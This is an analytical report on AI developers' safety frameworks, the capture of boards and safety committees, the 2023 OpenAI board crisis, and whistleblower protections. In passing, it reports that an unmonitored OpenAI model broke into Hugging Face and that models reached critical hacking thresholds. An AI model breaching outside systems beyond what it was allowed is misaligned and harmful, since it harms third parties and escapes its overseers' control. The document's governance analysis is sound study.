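OpenAI says it has already treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The rewritten clause would require this caution, which matters if the people who now exercise it leave. It would not stop someone from choosing easy pass marks or putting off the last test, so the company would also need to commit to a test plan before training ends.

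### The power to change the rule

A developer that can rewrite its own safety framework can avoid a rule without needing an exception to it. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the ways xAI weakened its commitments that year. The sequence doesn't show why xAI removed the thresholds, and without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding a constraint.

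Anthropic gives reasons for its changes, which makes them easier to judge. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it brought the standard into force for a new model. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The explanation is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing six months earlier, when the company was not about to be bound by the standard.

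In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the deadline to six months, reasoning that rushing would make the tests worse. The lessons it listed from the review included "more flexibility" and better tracking of compliance.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking in its safety framework. Eleven days later it announced changes to that framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The new measures were stricter, though the timing looks bad. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and accepted monitoring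 that uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that on 1 September the company classed the model as Critical under the existing framework, although a lower classification would have been more convenient for a company that wants to sell it.

The episode also shows the risk of leaving a rule unfinished. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still working out part of its response when it already had a model with such capabilities.

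Some legislatures limit their own power to change rules that affect them. Under the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election. A developer could adopt a similar rule under which stricter requirements apply at once, but looser ones don't apply to any model already in training or testing. Anthropic, by contrast, only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

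### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

The largest change so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy. In the previous version, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI, Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

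Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such AI make a strong case that even a malicious insider with full access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results.

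Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the US political climate had turned against regulation.
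- One company might be unable to meet the stricter requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has described the highest level of security for models as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It replaced the old promise with regular Risk Reports, a published list of nonbinding safety goals, and outside review in some circumstances.

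Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time magazine that the change was understandable but raised the danger of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises gradually and no single threshold sets off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when competition makes pausing difficult. If competition also justifies withdrawing the promise, the promise never offered much protection.

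Anthropic responds that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" and that it preferred to change the policy openly before reaching the higher levels. That is better than changing it in the middle of a decision, but the margin was thin. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automated research, though it said that confidently ruling this out was "increasingly difficult".

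In Davis's terms, the revision confined Anthropic's discretion less and structured it more. Before the revision, an outsider could ask a yes-or-no question about whether the company had deployed a model without the safeguards it had promised. Outsiders can now read a much fuller account of the company's reasoning, but the company can reach almost any conclusion. Some later amendments added checks. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. But a July amendment cut the guaranteed readership of the full Risk Reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people.

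### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several developers allow themselves to consider their rivals' behaviour. OpenAI's April 2025 framework permits it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

Before adjusting its requirements in response to a rival, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions do limit OpenAI's discretion, and the public acknowledgement is easy to check, but the judgement about overall risk is a much weaker limit. If attackers can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model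 that offers the same help may add little risk, so nearly any developer could pass this test once another had failed it. And if every developer keeps its safeguards only slightly more protective than those of the least careful developer, that developer sets the standard for all.

This problem is worse in Meta's framework, whose threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a threat. Read literally, the threshold would never apply again once any company had released such a model, because no later model would be unique. Unlike the previous version, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

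Anthropic's current clauses work in the opposite direction, because rivals' behaviour adds to its duties. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match them or delay until it can. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation the company gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

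Where a framework places the burden of proof matters as much as what it promises. OpenAI needs evidence before it relaxes its requirements, so its safeguards stay in place under uncertainty, whereas Anthropic's stricter duties begin only once there is evidence for them, and until then it is not bound by them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. When a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, Anthropic must get approval from the board and the trust, which provides some check, and it promises to explain the comparison.

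### Whether strict rules would be wrong rules

The best argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows how to write good rules for this technology. Anthropic's first policy required tests meant to leave a sixfold safety margin before the next threshold, but the company later admitted that its methods couldn't reliably measure such a margin. OpenAI wants written safety arguments before major training runs continue, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration.

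Strict rules can also bias the evidence. If finding that a model has crossed a threshold would force a ruinous pause, everyone involved has a reason to find that it hasn't. South Korea's reviewers check for a similar danger by asking whether a draft law costs too much to obey, since people who can't afford to comply have a reason to offer bribes. A milder rule may therefore protect the public better than a severe one if people are more likely to apply it honestly.

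This argument justifies vague thresholds better than it justifies vague procedures. A company can name the person who decides, set a deadline or require written reasons without any advance in the science of testing. The scores in the twelve-company study fit this distinction. The best available provisions on risk analysis would score only 39%, about half the score of the best governance provisions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies are failing to adopt known governance practices, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet.

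Judgement can also fail without improper influence. OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A rule requiring monitoring of every model with access to tools would not have depended on that estimate. OpenAI now has such a rule for training and tests involving its more capable models.

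Discretion is safest when it can only add caution. Anthropic, for example, is free to pause whenever it sees fit, and it used that freedom in November to hold back new models. Freedom to relax a requirement needs much tighter control, especially when the person who holds it gains from the launch. Extra caution can also do harm, for instance if defenders go without a model that would help them fix security flaws, but a company under commercial pressure is less likely to be too cautious than not cautious enough.

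An assessor can look for a pattern by collecting a developer's borderline calls. Suppose there were ten in a year, and the company resolved all ten in favour of launching. If each had really been as likely to go one way as the other, the chance of this would be:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The calls may not have been evenly balanced, so the number is not proof of anything about any one of them. It would justify reading all ten files, if someone had written down the reasons for each call at the time.

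## Capture of boards, trusts and safety committees

An oversight body is a board, committee, trust or officer that checks management's safety decisions. It is captured when those it oversees repeatedly steer it toward their own interests, which makes its checks worth little. Most of what scholars know about capture comes from studying government regulation.

### From Stigler to a standard of proof

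In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In the early 1930s, for example, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that competed with railways by serving two or more stations to 7,000 pounds, but let trucks that served only one station carry 14,000. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The article became the standard reference for the idea of regulatory capture, although it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

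Stigler worked backwards from effects to purposes. If an industry gained from a rule, the industry had probably obtained it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask a person who alleges capture to show three things:

- A defensible account of what the public interest required, specific enough that someone could prove it wrong.
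- A shift in policy away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest.
- Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a bad result is enough to prove capture. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes a case that shows how hard the standard is to meet. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was under way, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that favoured Citibank, and the Supreme Court deferred to it. Although this looks like capture, one can argue that freeing banks from fifty different sets of state fee rules makes credit cheaper, and the regulator may simply have read the statute that way. The first and third parts of the standard are therefore in doubt.

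Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American cases to meeting their standard for capture, but even there they find proof of the airlines' part in it elusive. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding. Engstrom (2013) adds that any claim of capture depends on working out what the regulator would otherwise have done, which is difficult.

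Such a high bar makes sense for a finding that an oversight body is captured, but it would be too high for an entry in a risk register. An assessor can record that a board gets all its information from management without showing that management has ever taken advantage of this.

Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but is still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. A safety committee could reach that point if its approval led staff and governments to stop checking for themselves. In an 1892 letter, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that supervised railways, because it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads" while supervising very little.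 Carpenter and Moss note that the letter proves what Olney expected of the commission but not what it did.

### Money, information, careers and outlook

Money is the most familiar means of capture. The US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and Kwak writes that it seemed to attract banks with the promise of lax regulation. A developer's outside director could face a milder version of this incentive if the director's fee is generous and management has a say in reappointment.

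Firms can capture even overseers who can't be bought by controlling the information they receive. A regulator may need data that only the industry has and lack the staff to question it. Firms can also overwhelm a regulator with complex material. A safety committee that receives 40,000 pages of test transcripts the night before a vote may learn about as much as one that receives ten favorable slides.

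Overseers may also hope to work for the people they oversee. A US telecommunications commissioner cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later for a senior job at Comcast, a company the commission regulated. Carpenter and Moss cite this as a plausible but unproven case of capture. The equivalent at an AI developer might be an outside adviser who hopes for a research post there.

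The last route is a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. According to ProMarket's summary, it arises because regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American regulators appear to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the public. Something similar could easily happen in AI, where a few companies with famous founders have much of the relevant expertise.

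Carpenter and Moss count a shared outlook as capture only if the industry deliberately cultivated it for private benefit. Under this definition, a director who believed before joining the board that faster AI progress would save lives is not captured. If every director believes this, an assessor should still record it, since nobody on the board is then likely to argue for waiting.

### When the overseer and the overseen share a company

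Unlike most regulators, a company's safety committee often has no staff of its own and no legal power to demand documents. Management may suggest the committee's members, arrange their pay and write the papers they read. This is not improper, and most corporate boards work in roughly the same way.

Capture of a company's board is harder to prove than capture of an outside regulator. When an airline lobbies its regulator, the meeting is a distinct event that an investigator can look for. Executives influence their own board every week because briefing directors is part of their job, so an investigator learns little from finding that influence. More specific acts are better evidence, such as leaving a test result out of a briefing, threatening a director or replacing one who objected.

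A company's board does not exist only to serve the public, so the standard for judging what an overseer should have done also has to change. The natural substitute for the public interest is the body's own mandate. For the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, this is the nonprofit's mission, while for the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, it is mostly the interests of shareholders.

Company directors do have one power that few regulators have, which is to dismiss the chief executive.

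### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its work. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

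According to Fan and Nguyen, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return by Saturday. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees told the directors in a signed letter that the board lacked the competence to oversee the company. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had a job for everyone, and they threatened to move there unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, remarked that "surprises are bad" and wanted OpenAI to change how it was governed.

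Late on Tuesday the parties reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Altman also faced an internal investigation into his conduct.

In May 2024 Toner gave some of the old board's reasons for firing Altman in a podcast interview. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to whether the launch was reckless, but it doesn't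 address whether the board should have heard about it first.

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation, examining more than 30,000 documents and holding dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board when the summary was published.

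OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell how the law firm weighed Toner's claim about safety processes. Taylor and Summers, the two directors who oversaw the review, joined the board under the deal that reinstated Altman. This doesn't show that they influenced the result, but it gives outsiders a good reason to want to read the full report.

### What Musk v. OpenAI added

Several of the people involved testified under oath in spring 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. Toner described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he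 spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he prepared it at the board's request. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman rejected these descriptions and told the court that he was honest.

Sutskever's earlier deposition, in October 2025, makes the old board look better motivated but less careful. One allegation in the memo was that Altman had misreported to Murati a colleague's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review by an internal safety panel. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, had not asked the colleague, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said Altman's removal was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

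Sutskever also said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. This may be the most interesting evidence of capture in the affair, although it concerns the period before the crisis. If a chief scientist with serious concerns thinks the board is too friendly with the chief executive to hear them, the board isn't providing much of a check. But Sutskever never tested this belief, and those directors might have listened.

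The trial also showed that Altman discussed the new board with Microsoft. GeekWire describes a text conversation from 21 November 2023 in which Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too risky, and Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it". Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

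Nadella also testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft put forward 13 or 14 candidates and that none of its preferred ones got a seat at first. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined later.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports. The testimony is still useful evidence, but the court did not decide who was right.

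### A captured board, or one that lost its support

The strongest part of the case for capture is the evidence of deliberate action. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped choose the people who would oversee him, and he consulted Microsoft, the company's largest investor, about them. In a statement published by Microsoft (2023), Altman said he was returning with the new board and with Nadella's support. Microsoft's job offer made the employees' threat to leave far more credible. The employees also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

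Microsoft had other reasons to act, however. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he feared a mass departure of staff, wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers, and hoped to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk or founding a rival. A company protecting its supply of AI models might have done the same even if it did not care how closely anyone oversaw Altman.

It is harder to say what the old board should have done. If it should have dismissed Altman and stood by that decision, reinstating him was a shift away from its duty. If it should have investigated first and heard his side, the November deal, which included an investigation, brought OpenAI closer to the right course. WilmerHale's conclusion fits either view, because a board can have the discretion to make an unwise decision.

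Even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give way. According to Sutskever's deposition, when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied in effect that this could be consistent with the mission. That could have been true if the company had simply closed, but most of its researchers were threatening to go to Microsoft, where they could have kept building the same technology without a nonprofit overseeing them.

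On the other reading, the board caused its own defeat. Nadella said he never received a specific explanation for the dismissal. Employees had to weigh years of working with Altman against the board's sentence about his candour. An oversight body needs the cooperation of the people who carry out its decisions, and they can reasonably expect reasons. Sutskever himself signed the letter calling for Altman's return and testified that he did so to save the company.

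This explains the employees' anger better than it explains their demands. People who objected only to the secrecy could have asked for the evidence or an independent inquiry. The letter instead called on every director to resign, although most of its signatories had presumably not seen the evidence in Sutskever's memo.

The public evidence does not prove that OpenAI's board was captured, because capture has to be repeated and this was a single reversal with a respectable argument in its favour. The episode does show that the board's power to dismiss the chief executive depended on the consent of the staff and the main investor. Directors at other developers presumably noticed this dependence. Carpenter and Moss mention theories in which a regulator wants to serve the public but fears retaliation. A board with the same fear would never provoke a crisis, so outsiders would have nothing to investigate.

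### Oversight structures in late 2026

The main developers have very different arrangements:

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Alphabet's board, for Google | Boards of Meta and SpaceX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints it | The nonprofit's board, where Altman has one of eight seats | The sitting trustees | Shareholders. The two founders hold just over half the votes | Shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each control most of the votes |
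| Who can dismiss it | The nonprofit's board | Trustees serve short terms. A large majority of shareholders can end the arrangement | The same shareholders | The same founders |
| What it can block | Any release, on safety or security grounds | Releases that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals' risks. Otherwise it acts through the directors it elects | Anything, in principle | Anything, in principle |
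| What it sees unfiltered | Its chair may observe the company's board meetings. Management gives the safety briefings | Full Risk Reports, and outside reviews that it can demand | No published guarantee | No published guarantee |
| Has it overruled management? | It has requested two delays, without pushback | No public case | No public case involving a model | No public case involving a model |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal veto, and its position has improved since OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. At that stage, according to The Decoder, the committee could delay a release together with the full board. It can now halt one itself. The committee has only four members to cover a remit that, Fortune (2025) reports, Kolter sees as ranging from weapons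 of mass destruction to chatbots that damage users' mental health.

OpenAI's undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware make capture harder. Both attorneys general can meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, must receive notice before major changes to the nonprofit's rights, and can hire experts at OpenAI's expense. Management doesn't appoint, pay or brief them the way it does a committee. They can't run the company's safety testing, but they can ask the committee whether anyone is obstructing it.

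The committee is most vulnerable to control of the information it receives. In autumn 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to it and to two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that OpenAI's handling of their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns, though they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. If they are right, the committee could keep its veto but stop hearing about the problems that would lead it to use that power.

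Even basic facts about who does the safety work are disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The committee could settle the matter by asking to meet the team.

OpenAI has also held models back. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) describes the August decision to slow Astra's development, and *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Neither decision shows that the committee overruled anyone, since management may have reached the same conclusion first. OpenAI could help outsiders judge its oversight by publishing who proposed each delay.

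Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management than OpenAI's committee, but have less direct control over releases. They choose their own successors and elect most of the company's directors, so in principle they could install a board that would dismiss the chief executive. Like OpenAI's old board, they could then face staff threatening to leave, and shareholders could threaten to end the trust. The trustees have never publicly opposed management on a release, so nobody knows how they would respond to such pressure.

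Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a public company, and has no comparable outside overseer. Its founders spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Alphabet's directors also oversee a search engine, a video site and a cloud business, so they are unlikely to look closely at every model. But because Alphabet is profitable, the laboratory doesn't have to launch on time to secure its next round of funding.

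Capture is a poor description of the risk at Meta and SpaceX. Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta and can replace the whole board, so directors may defer to him without anyone steering them away from their task. A founder with that much power could also impose a delay that investors opposed, so the outcome depends heavily on one person's judgement. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI, now part of SpaceX, linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about release, so a director who wanted to object would have no rule to cite.

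### Warning signs

Many obvious signs of capture also appear in healthy companies. Overseers who simply agree with management will approve most of its proposals, and management may avoid proposing anything the overseers would reject.

| Sign | Would a healthy company show it? | What an assessor could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The overseers approve every release | Often | Whether their questions ever changed a plan |
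| They share management's views and social circle | Often, since the field is small | Whether anyone is asked to argue the opposite case |
| Executives supply all their information | Often | Whether they can question testers in private |
| Papers arrive too late to read | Occasionally, in an emergency | Delivery dates over a year |
| Management loosens a rule soon after an overseer invokes it | Occasionally, if the rule is bad | Who first asked for the change, and when |
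| They learn of a major launch or incident from the press | Rarely | When management knew |
| A member who objected loses the seat | Rarely | Who proposed the removal, and the stated reason |

A sign is useful to the extent that it is more common in captured bodies than in healthy ones. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% estimate that a committee is captured. Suppose also that 95% of captured committees and 80% of healthy ones approve every release in a given year. After a year of unanimous approvals, the estimate should be:

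(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

It has barely moved. Now suppose that 30% of captured committees but only 3% of healthy ones lose a member who objected. If this happens, the estimate rises much further:

(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.03) ≈ 71%

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An assessor should still spend more time on departures and missing information than on counting approvals.

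A developer could also produce better evidence by having each overseer read the raw test results and write down a provisional decision before hearing management's recommendation. The company would keep these notes and compare them with the final votes. If the overseers moved toward management's position in nine out of ten disagreements, and management almost never moved toward theirs, that would be the kind of repeated shift Carpenter and Moss look for. Management might have had the better arguments, so the assessor would then need to read what it told the overseers between their provisional decisions and the final votes.

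## Whistleblower channels

An oversight body that hears only from management can miss a problem that a dozen employees know about. A whistleblower channel lets those employees report it to someone outside their chain of command. In the ambulance purchase, the engineer's complaint about the contract manager is unlikely to be acted on if the engineer can take it only to that manager.

The law forbids retaliation against people who make some kinds of reports, known as protected disclosures. The law does not cover many other reports, so an assessor also needs to know which ones the company itself promises to protect.

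### What an assessor checks

Most of the criteria come from two documents. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum rules that member states write into national law. ISO 37002, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2021, is guidance on running a reporting system, from receiving a report to closing the case. An assessor can turn the directive into a list of questions:

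| Question | The directive's answer | A weak answer at an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may report? | Anyone who learned of the problem through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current employees only |
| About what? | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | Crimes only |
| To whom? | An impartial person or department | The executive who approved the launch |
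| Who learns the reporter's name? | Only staff authorised to handle reports, with few exceptions | The reporter's manager |
| By when? | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback within three months of that | "As soon as practicable" |
| Who must prove what after a dismissal? | The employer must prove it had other grounds | The employee must prove the motive |
| Where else can the reporter go? | To a public authority at any time, and to the press in some circumstances | Nowhere |

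To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. They keep that protection if they make an honest mistake, and their motives don't matter. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem.

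The rule about proof matters because the employer holds most of the evidence. An employee who reported a hidden test result in March and lost their job in April can easily show both dates but would struggle to show their manager's motive.

The directive's weakest point for AI is that it covers only breaches of law, and a company can release a dangerous model without breaking the law. ISO 37002 defines wrongdoing more broadly, as acts or omissions that can cause harm. A developer's own policy should use the broader definition and name the breaches that matter most, such as ignoring the safety framework or misleading an outside evaluator.

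An assessor can test the investigator's independence by asking who would investigate a complaint about the chief executive. If it would be a lawyer who reports to the chief executive, the channel will probably work for complaints about junior staff but fail for complaints about senior leaders, which matter most.

### Reports, dissent, leaks and resignations

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing to people who can act on it, though news reports often call anyone who criticises an employer a whistleblower. Suppose a tester believes that a colleague deleted a result on biological weapons. Telling the board's safety committee is whistleblowing. Arguing in a meeting that the result deserves more weight is internal dissent. Sending the result to a newspaper without permission is a leak, which may also be whistleblowing if the official channels have failed. Quitting and announcing that the company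 is reckless is a public resignation.

An assessor should distinguish between leaks, dissent and resignations because they point to different faults. A leak may mean that the whistleblower channel failed or that staff didn't trust it. Staff can dissent without a hotline if managers tolerate it. A resignation may not involve any information that the company tried to hide.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the city council, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, invited him to testify. His warning was a judgement about the race to build powerful AI, so his departure was a public resignation. If he gave the council specific evidence that Anthropic had broken a rule or concealed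 a danger, that part of his testimony would be whistleblowing.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, resigned around the start of October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which is based on TechCrunch's account of his essay in The Atlantic, reports that he criticised the company's reliance on trial and error. He wrote that he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening its monitoring and work with outside evaluators.

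Robinson's essay is also a public resignation. The incidents he cited were already known, and he did not describe a report that OpenAI had ignored. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes. A better hotline would do little to fix that lack of time, but an assessor would still want to interview him because, as someone who wrote the launch reports, he would know whether anybody had pressed for softer wording.

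### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, unless they have signed away the right. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company and prohibited them from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

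Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI's handling of safety, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. On 22 May, Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, some of them bearing Altman's signature from April 2023. The company could also exclude former staff from the sales where they could turn their equity into cash.

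OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the clause also bound the company. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and apologised for not changing the wording sooner.

Altman's signature does not prove he knew that the clause let the company use equity to keep former staff quiet, since executives often sign long documents without reading them closely. An assessor doesn't need to settle whether he knew, because knowing about that power and granting it without noticing both point to weaknesses in the company's controls. In either case, someone whose job is to protect whistleblowers should review exit terms before the company uses them.

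OpenAI's statement that it never took back any equity is also less reassuring than it sounds. A threat can silence people without anyone carrying it out. Someone with $2 million at stake who sees a 10% chance of losing it faces an expected cost of:

$2,000,000 × 0.10 = $200,000

Few people would pay that much to publish a criticism. An assessor could have found the problem by reading the exit papers, without waiting for a complaint.

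In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that prevent criticism about risk, to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate public warnings when other routes fail. In July, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

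### The law in late 2026

As Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower laws did little for the people who signed the letter. Those laws mostly protect employees who report violations of the law, and the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. Newer laws fill part of the gap:

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Other staff, contractors and disclosures to the press |
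| EU directive, with the AI Act | Anyone with a link through work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Dangers that break no EU law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for companies listed in the US | Employees, and those of contractors | Fraud on shareholders, some other frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Dangers that involve no such breach |
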